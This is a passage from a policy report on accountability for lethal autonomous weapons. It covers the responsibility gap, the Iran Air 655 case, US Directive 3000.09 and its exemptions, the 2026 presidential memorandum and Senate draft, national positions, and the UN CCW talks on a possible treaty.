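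The developer may have trained the seeker on too few images of wet vehicles, perhaps years earlier. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University, calls this "temporal accountability collapse" because the link to the original human mistake is obscured by the time somebody dies. A developer who deliberately built the seeker to hit ambulances could be prosecuted, but one who made an honest mistake and disclosed the test results almost certainly could not. Human Rights Watch warns that programmers and operators would blame each other. Crootof answers that courts regularly settle such disputes, which is true if they can get the records.

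The approving official read the trial report and accepted the munition anyway. This official knew the most and had the most time to think, yet war crimes law barely applies to someone who neither launched the weapon nor commanded those who did. Crootof describes the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn's proposal for "procurement responsibility", under which officials would answer for objectively foreseeable failures in reviewing a weapon. She objects that this is criminal negligence under another name. She is probably right, but the proposal would put responsibility on the person who could have prevented every such strike by rejecting the munition.

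### Can somebody take responsibility anyway?

The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that whoever releases a weapon answers for what it does. Sparrow finds this an odd way to treat weapons advertised as smart, and thinks it becomes unfair to officers once machines really choose their own targets. For present weapons, the reply works well if the commander knew the error rate and could set the conditions of engagement. A commander without that knowledge and freedom would be answering for other people's decisions.

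Another proposal is for a general or minister to volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do, even if that person had no other part in it. Everyone would know whom to blame, and the volunteer would have a strong reason to read the trial reports. Because the responsibility is accepted voluntarily, the arrangement also avoids some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow. But consent cannot make someone guilty, and a court could not convict a minister of a war crime that the minister neither intended nor knew about. The proposal is better suited to answerability, where the penalty is resignation or dismissal.

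In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems, Reed argues for a mechanism that can assign accountability. She notes that the UN experts affirmed accountability as a guiding principle but that little progress has followed. The principle has little effect until a state names the office that is accountable.

Blame can also be shared, since the developer, the official and the commander may each have been somewhat careless. But a criminal court cannot add their faults together. If each knew a third of the relevant facts, the court cannot combine their knowledge to find that one of them knew an ambulance would be hit.

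Sceptics add that hospitals, airlines and banks also cause harm that no individual can fairly answer for. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm; nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and prosecutors may bring no charges, as with the German colonel who called in the 2009 air strike at Kunduz. Human Rights Watch replies that a soldier who commits a crime is at least liable for it, whereas a machine could repeat an unlawful killing many times before any human had a duty to stop it.

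That reply is strong for killings that would be murder if a human carried them out. It is weaker for the ambulance case, because a human pilot might have made the same honest mistake and gone unpunished. But a software fault can repeat the mistake across a whole stock of munitions, while a soldier's bad judgment affects only that soldier's shots.

Requiring meaningful human control is often proposed as a solution, but the person in control may still lack a guilty mind. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" without such control, in which nobody can clearly tell who is responsible. Crootof accepts that requiring it would identify a person in charge, but points out that this person might make a careful, well-informed decision and the weapon might still go wrong.

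### Blame for the nearest person

A human supervisor can also become a scapegoat for a failure they had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

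Crootof summarises one of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 with 228 people on board. The aircraft stalled so severely that it was outside the stall alarm's working range, and the alarm went silent. When the pilot took the right steps to recover, the alarm started again, as if he were making things worse. Calling this pilot error leaves out the designers, whose alarm discouraged the correct response.

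Operators sometimes deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone instead of the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's poor safety culture, which no criminal court examined.

To tell a culpable operator from a scapegoat, an investigator should ask whether the person had enough time, enough information and the authority to stop the machine. The operator watching ten munitions had the authority but probably lacked the time. If the ministry charges that operator anyway, the families will see somebody punished, but the charge will not fix the fault that makes the seeker fail in rain.

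### What the families of Iran Air 655 obtained

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship carried Aegis, a new combat system that can engage targets automatically, but the crew authorised this shot. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, but the US Navy's own inquiry found that the equipment had worked and that the crew, under stress, had misread its data.

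The victims' heirs sued in the United States and lost because the exclusion for combat activities barred their claim. Human Rights Watch explains that the government is also immune from claims arising in a foreign country and from claims over policy choices, which could include the choice of a weapon. The manufacturer of the ship's air-defence system was immune too, because the claim concerned combat. American contractors have a separate defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not conceal a known danger. British law is only somewhat more open to such claims. The UK Supreme Court let soldiers' families sue the Ministry of Defence over deaths in Iraq, but said that high-level policy and decisions in the heat of battle would remain protected.

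A claimant who got past immunity would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian death would not prove a defect, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. Proof would require expert analysis of software that the government could keep secret.

The families were eventually paid because Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice and the United States settled in 1996 for $61.8 million. The United States never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. The US government had offered compensation shortly after the attack, and Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame.

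Few victims have a government that will pursue their case for years. The others mostly depend on voluntary payments, such as the roughly $32 million the United States paid to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and early 2007. These payments reach some people whom no court would help. But the government that caused the harm decides whom to pay and how much, and does not have to disclose what went wrong.

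### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof wants to turn this practice into a legal duty. Her 2016 article proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state must pay even if no individual committed a crime. For autonomous weapons she recommends strict liability, under which the victim would have to prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness. Carelessness inside complex software is very hard to prove, and the state is best placed to reduce the risk. Strict liability affects both how often and how carefully a state uses a weapon, because the state must pay even for accidents that care would not have prevented.

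Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to such a scheme, which is a serious objection. It also argues that compensation is different from accountability because it condemns no one and does little to deter. This objection is less serious, since Crootof would keep criminal trials for people who act intentionally or recklessly. Another problem is that an army could avoid strict liability if it applied only to autonomous weapons. The army could use artillery instead, even where that would kill more civilians, or have an operator approve each target in a second or two and argue that the weapon was not autonomous.

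A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons. It starts from the fact that nobody is liable under international law for harm that is lawful but unintended, however many civilians are hurt. This wider scheme would remove the incentive to switch to artillery and would cover civilians killed by the munition with the flawed chip, where the state probably broke no rule. It would also cost states at war far more. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) contrasts a general scheme with bodies created for a single crisis, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, which help only the victims of that crisis.

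Both later articles are about compensation for civilians. The crew of a military ambulance are not civilians, so their families could still receive nothing unless the states that drafted the scheme chose to include medical personnel.

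## What conditions does the United States set on letting machines use force?

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, sets out what Pentagon officials must check before troops receive a weapon that can choose its own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, and the department reissued the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, called the new text "not a major policy change" and said that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

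The 2012 definition described weapons that act without further intervention by a "human operator", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 2023 text has only "operator", but the word still means a person, so the change is less important than it looks.

### A standard with no minimum

The central rule in the Department of Defense's directive is that designers must build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The rule does not require anyone to approve each shot or watch the weapon as it works. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The commander in the ambulance case arguably made all of those decisions by choosing the munition, the box and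 the half hour, so the munition could meet the standard with nobody supervising it.

The directive does not explain what makes a level of human judgment appropriate. Just Security reports that American diplomats called this vagueness deliberate in 2016, and a US government paper argued in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. There is good reason for the vagueness, since a sailor who had to approve every interception during a missile attack would often be too late, while an officer planning a raid may have hours. But it also prevents outsiders from telling when a weapon falls below the standard. The department decides what is appropriate and judges its own weapons. Its senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

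The directive's more concrete rules require controls that operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train operators and certify the training. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

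The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, come closest to requiring a stop button. One of them requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It does not specify who or what must deactivate the system, or how quickly. A munition that had lost its radio link might comply by shutting itself down, but it would first have to detect that something was wrong.

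### What the tests have to establish

Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum for either, so this rule would allow an area 500 km wide as long as the weapon stayed inside it.

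Tests must also show that the weapon is robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary defines this phrase as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, whereas "minimize" ordinarily suggests the lowest achievable risk. A seeker that mistakes one ambulance in twenty for a troop carrier after rain would not automatically fail. Officials would have to decide whether that rate was acceptable for the intended use, and the directive gives them no figure for this.

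American policy is stricter about telling soldiers what the tests found. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that training and doctrine are available and that commanders and operators use them to understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions. The ministry that withheld the results of its rain trials from the unit would have violated this policy, regardless of how a court judged the strike.

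Testing continues after the weapon is in service. The department must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must test any new operating state, including one that results from machine learning. Reviewers must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This work takes staff and money. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees much of it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

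### Two reviews, and the ways around them

In addition to testing and an ordinary legal review, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

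At the first stage, the officials examine a design and a set of plans. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's targeting logic and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second stage, they need evidence, including a completed legal review and demonstrations that people can exercise judgment over the weapon. Formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design, so early research can go ahead without senior approval. But fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use.

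The directive has a flowchart for deciding which weapons need these reviews. The table applies the flowchart's questions to the munition that hit the ambulance, in the version that chose its own targets, and to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to override it.

| Question | Munition sent into the box | Ship's self-defence gun |
|---|---|---|
| Has an earlier senior review covered it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | No. "Military vehicles" is a class of target, which no operator has narrowed to a specific group | No. It selects the missiles itself |
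| Is it a supervised weapon that defends a crewed platform or staffed base against urgent or massed attack, by engaging only equipment? | No. It goes looking for vehicles to attack | Yes, so it is exempt |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, by engaging only equipment? | No | Not needed |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No. It carries a warhead | Not needed |
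| Result | Senior review before development and again before fielding | Approval through ordinary procurement rules |

The munition would still need the reviews if a person supervised it, because it would still be an offensive weapon. If an operator selected each target vehicle, it would be exempt from those reviews, but testing, legal review and the judgment standard would still apply. The directive does not cover the remotely piloted version at all, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand.

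Approval can also limit how commanders use a weapon years later. If the reviewers had accepted the munition for dry weather only, a commander who released it in the rain would have broken the rule that forces must use such weapons consistently with their testing and approval.

The exemption for the gun is sensible at sea, where a missile leaves the crew only seconds to react and there may be few civilians nearby. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised fire, and two of his own men were wounded. The episode is weak evidence that a person would judge better than a machine,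 because a person made the mistake. But his point about surroundings is good, because a sensor over the ocean has far fewer harmless objects to mistake for a missile than a sensor on a city street.

The directive does not make that distinction. Its exemption depends on supervision, defence and the type of target, so it would also cover a gun protecting a base in the middle of a city. Limiting the gun to "materiel", the military word for equipment, keeps it from targeting people as such, but aircraft are also materiel. The crew of the USS Vincennes believed they were defending their ship against a fighter when they shot down Iran Air 655. If they had left a supervised system to fire automatically, the exemption would have covered it.

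Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends heavily on how the department intends to use it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so a drone able to choose its own targets can avoid senior review if nobody plans to use it that way. Officials have to document that an exemption applies, but a working group of specialists advises them only on request. The main protection against a later change of plan is a rule that commanders may not use or modify the weapon outside its exemption without senior approval. Commanders would have to follow that rule under the pressure of war, perhaps when jamming had made operator control impossible.

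In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment, because other parts of the directive impose them. The department must tell Congress about a waiver but does not need its consent.

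### Faster approval for defensive weapons

Weapons that don't require senior review get only the ordinary legal and safety checks, which the Pentagon has begun to speed up for weapons and sensors that counter drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval while the paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

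Many counter-drone weapons have a human operator throughout, and the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. But a supervised gun that picks out incoming drones by itself could qualify for the same exemption as the ship's gun, and would then receive only the quicker checks. Commanders may have a strong case for speed when drones are already attacking their troops. The memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, so approving a doubtful system may now be easier than rejecting it.

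### What officials say about the loop

In 2026, the wider policy has been to adopt AI faster. In a January memo, the Pentagon said it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a preparatory project is meant to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, and that the command is not expected to exist for another year.

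Neither announcement repeals the directive. Its testing requirements apply however the department buys a weapon, and its broad definition of fielding covers prototypes that troops use in operations. A frontline unit that used an autonomous munition in combat could not avoid senior review by calling it an experiment.

The targeting manual of April 2026 goes further and foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. Bloomberg's report on the manual, republished by NDTV, quotes a warning that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

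These passages show that planners regard completely autonomous systems with an offensive role as a possible necessity, but they do not authorise any weapon. They come from a manual on how to plan attacks, and such a system would still need approval under the directive. The planners' view makes the Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg harder to interpret. The official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

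The second statement is more specific and goes beyond what the directive requires. The directive lets a ship's gun select and strike missiles by itself, without a senior review. The statement could still be accurate if the gun runs on older software that the department does not count as AI, or if the department had no AI-driven weapon of that kind in use in June 2026. Either way, the official described practice at the time and did not announce a rule, so the department could later approve an autonomous weapon without changing its policy.

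The directive sets out how three officials can authorise a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and the public does not know whether they have ever done so. It is therefore more permissive than what Just Security described in July as a natural reading, that the United States does not currently authorise such weapons. Just Security found no reports of such a deployment and no direct statement from the department ruling it out. The reply to Bloomberg comes close, but covers only "AI technologies".

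### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The new version should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether the update should keep the judgment standard, the two senior reviews or the exemptions.

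No update had appeared in public sources by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest the public can read. The Pentagon may have missed the date, or it may have issued a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual. In the second case, the defence committees in Congress should have received notice and an explanation. Outsiders cannot go to court over the delay, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

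The memorandum also has a clause headed "Accountability", but it does not directly address who is responsible when an AI system causes a wrongful death. Its first sentence forbids developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The second requires the use of AI to respect civil liberties, constitutional protections and the laws on Americans' privacy. The third makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for ensuring that "these obligations" are met at every level of command.

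"These obligations" can only mean those in the previous two sentences, neither of which mentions the use of force, the law of war or civilians in other countries. The clause would cover an officer whose unit used AI to spy unlawfully on Americans, but not the commander who sent the munition into the box. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise lists the clause's subjects as censorship, bias and surveillance, though it also describes commanders as "personally" accountable, a word the memorandum does not use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service. That criticism concerns whether officials will honour the clause where it does apply, and the omission of force is a separate weakness.

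The omission does not give commanders immunity, because the law of war, military law and the directive's rule on appropriate care still bind them. Another clause of the memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable laws and policies, including the law of war, but it does not name any person who must answer when a system fails. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says more broadly that the memorandum preserves "clear lines of accountability". The memorandum leaves existing accountability for the use of force unchanged.

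Much of the rest of the memorandum concerns suppliers and procurement, but its definition of controllability could affect how people supervise weapons. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. That definition covers someone who could stop the munition before impact, but it arguably also covers an engineer who learned of the ambulance crew's deaths the next day and sent a software patch to every other munition. The update could rule out the second reading by stating that an operator must be able to intervene before the weapon strikes.

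### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The order to update the directive has reopened an argument over what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that it should extend to the software that directs weapons. The directive defines a system by what it does, not by what it is made of. Suppose a program combines the feeds from a dozen sensors, picks a target and sends the nearest drone. The program has made the lethal choice, even though the drone delivers the explosive. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

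CSIS bases its case on the war in Ukraine, where it says drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone still needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. No army can keep adding drones indefinitely if each needs that many people, so software will take over more of the coordination. CSIS urges the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy immediately, and does not intend the wider definition to slow the shift to software. It describes indefinite caution as a choice with its own risks.

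The proposal's scope is too broad. After giving its definition, CSIS says the directive would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which goes well beyond that definition. A program that decides which artillery battery gets fuel first can contribute to a death, but nobody would call it a weapon. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI. If most of them needed senior approval, the three officials would either delay the projects or approve systems they had hardly examined.

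The narrower definition is workable but may change less than CSIS expects. In American military usage, a weapon system includes the equipment that a weapon needs to function. If a program passes its chosen target straight to a launcher and the launcher fires, the two together are arguably already an autonomous weapon system. If a person approves each target first, an operator has intervened, and the software would fall outside CSIS's definition, as it does the present one, even though that approval can become a formality.

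Just Security would keep the existing categories but clarify them. It recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined, citing the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks and their attacks violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original group as a target could be held responsible. It also recommends that the directive say where software agents fit. Its position on this is close to that of CSIS, since it accepts that autonomy may come to lie less in any single weapon and more in a network of connected platforms.

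Just Security's approach is more practical because it would not force every AI project through a process designed for weapons, but it leaves open what a person must do to select a target. One click is probably enough, because the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may propose targets as long as the operator controls the decision to select them. This is so even though the glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which might suggest that an officer who merely agrees with a program's choice has not selected anything. An updated directive could address this weakness without calling the software a weapon by requiring that the operator have the time and information to reject a proposed target.

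### The Senate's alternative

The Pentagon can easily rewrite a directive, and some senators want to put its main rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, five days after the president's memorandum. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would enact both the judgment standard and the existing review process. Most of the language came from Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

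The draft would add several requirements that the directive lacks or leaves vague. Systems would have to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or stop an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control. Read strictly, these requirements would rule out a munition designed to work with no possibility of human intervention, which the directive permits with senior approval. The draft is less clear about a munition that has a stop function but loses its communications link when jammed. It would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

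Two of the draft's provisions would matter most to investigators. One would require systems to record the data and logic behind their selection of targets. The other would require the department to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. With these, an inquiry into the ambulance strike could establish what the seeker had detected and whether the same software had made the same mistake elsewhere. The provisions may still be changed or dropped, because the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

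## What have other governments promised, alone and together?

Most governments with advanced weapons promise that people will stay in control of machines that use force, but few specify what control requires. The American directive at least names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, which is more than many other governments publish.

### Six national positions

The table compares six states. For Britain, France, China and Russia, the last column relies mainly on what their delegates said in September 2026, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. For Israel and Ukraine, it relies on two press accounts of the November conference, ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість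 про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). "None known" means that no such rule is public, though the government may have secret ones.

| State | Governing document | What a human must decide | Who approves | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | JSP 936 (2024), under a 2022 policy on AI in defence | No fixed list; human involvement must suit the context | Officials whose seniority rises with the risk | Wants talks to continue; did not ask for binding rules |
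| France | Ministerial policy of 2019; ethics committee opinion of 2021 | The mission, and its limits on targets, time and area | No dedicated approval route known | Open to negotiating an instrument; did not say whether it should bind |
| China | Position papers submitted to the UN; no internal directive known | Weapons must stay under human control | None known | Supports developing rules by consensus |
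| Russia | Defence ministry concept of 2022 | Human control, in a form each state chooses | None known | Sees no need for new restrictions |
| Israel | No directive on autonomous weapons known | Diplomats promise human judgment; no detailed rule known | No dedicated approval route known | Opposed a binding result |
| Ukraine | No directive on autonomous weapons known | Officials say a person decides on strikes; no detailed rule known | No dedicated approval route known | Supported or was willing to accept a protocol |

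JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, so it covers target-selection software and software agents, which the American directive mostly leaves out. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks and record how they address them, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI. The directive classifies projects by risk but does not specify which decisions in an attack a person must make.

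The British government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked it to define the term, but it declined, so the promise is hard to test. A press report in June 2026 suggested that Britain might allow AI to choose targets. This would not clearly break the existing policy, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An officer who set the area and time limits might count as involved.

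France has drawn a clearer line, but it forbids little. Its ministers have promised since 2019 not to hand life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 the defence ministry's advisory ethics committee described such a machine as one that can change its own rules of operation and leave the framework its commanders set. The committee accepted other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, subject to conditions. The munition that hit the ambulance would probably be among the weapons it accepted, since it stayed inside its assigned area and followed its target profile.

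China's position has a similar weakness. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its paper that year described such weapons as having all of five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they kill indiscriminately. A weapon with a working off switch would not fit that description, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

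Russia promises the least. Its delegate said in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control themselves. An outsider cannot tell whether Russia has broken a rule of that kind.

### Promises made together

NATO members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles are political commitments that each ally has to turn into its own rules. NATO has no court that could hear a complaint from the families of people killed by an autonomous system.

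The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life, and train operators to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain and France but not Russia or China. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omits this.

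A third set of promises comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. China and the United States both backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the summit's text. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information about their oversight where national security allows.

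Nobody can sue a state for ignoring any of these documents. They can still have practical effects, because allies that want their forces to work together have a reason to adopt common tests and training. They might also help a claimant, because a state that has promised to train operators about a system's limits will find it harder to argue that it was not feasible to tell the commander about the rain trials. But Russia has joined none of the three, and the number of signatures fell in 2026, which suggests that even voluntary promises have become harder to obtain.

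### Eleven principles and a set of elements

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Some affirm that the law of war applies fully, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and that states should ensure accountability through a responsible chain of command. Others cover weapons reviews, hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the technology. Another is that the weapons should not be described as if they were human. The principles are not binding, and a government could accept all eleven without changing any of its weapons.

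In 2023, governments asked the experts for something closer to a draft, "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted the elements on 4 September 2026. The elements describe the weapons, restate the law and its prohibitions, require "control and human judgment", list ways to reduce risk, and address accountability.

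InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the agreed description covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A state therefore could not avoid the description by using one drone to search and another to strike. An earlier official draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), added that a weapon still qualifies if a person sets its target parameters.

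The description also has an exception for a "specific group of targets", much like the American rule on semi-autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the attackers must have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If they give the machine only a category, and it determines which objects fit, the weapon is autonomous. The description therefore covers the munition in the ambulance case. This explanation is clearer than anything in the American directive, but it is only the chair's statement of a shared understanding. Turkey regards the whole description as merely descriptive and open to later change.

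Negotiators cut a good deal from the text in the last days. Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development and to ethics disappeared after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Brazil's delegate complained that the final version fails to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Every NATO member, including the United States, had accepted two of the dropped terms, reliability and traceability, in a voluntary document in 2021, but not all of them wanted the same words in a text that might become a treaty.

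Drafting was difficult partly because the text was not a treaty but might become one. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains why he removed one paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" could make existing legal duties look optional. He left the subject for future negotiations.

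### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, one prohibiting certain autonomous weapons outright and the other setting conditions on all the rest. France and Spain saw this structure in the September text, but Cuba complained that the text did not properly reflect it. They may disagree because a tier of prohibitions can either repeat existing law or add to it.

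A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war adds little, since using them is already unlawful, but it would be useful if it forced governments to test whether a weapon can comply. The ICRC, commenting in August 2026 on an earlier draft, wanted a new ban on developing or using weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

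In the second tier, the ICRC wanted states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Earlier drafts included this limit, but the chair's July text did not.

A government that accepted both tiers would have to check all its weapons, including those still in development. It would have to give up a munition programmed to look for people carrying rifles, whatever its error rate. It could keep the munition that hit the ambulance, because that munition targets troop carriers, which are military by nature, and the ban on targeting people would not protect the soldiers inside. But it would have to test the seeker in realistic and varied conditions, tell users the results, and set limits that made the effects foreseeable. The rule on targets would not have saved the ambulance, because the seeker took it for a permitted target, but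 disclosing the results of the rain trials might have.

Many states would describe the purpose of the second tier as meaningful human control. The phrase spread after 2013 through the work of Article 36, a British campaign group, but states have never agreed on a definition. Supporters generally want the user to understand the weapon, know enough about where it will operate, and be able to limit or stop it, but they don't necessarily want someone to have to approve each shot.

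The September text has "control and human judgment" instead, which combines "control", the word most treaty supporters prefer, with "judgment", the word the United States uses. Italy's delegate said people can exercise both "directly or indirectly". Turkey said the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control in every phase. On that reading, the phrase may require no more than the American standard does. If "meaningful" enters a treaty without a list of minimum conditions, governments could read it just as loosely. The treaty's specific requirements for the user, such as knowing the seeker's error rate, will therefore matter more than whether it includes the word "meaningful".

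### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying *The Guardian*, reports that they wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

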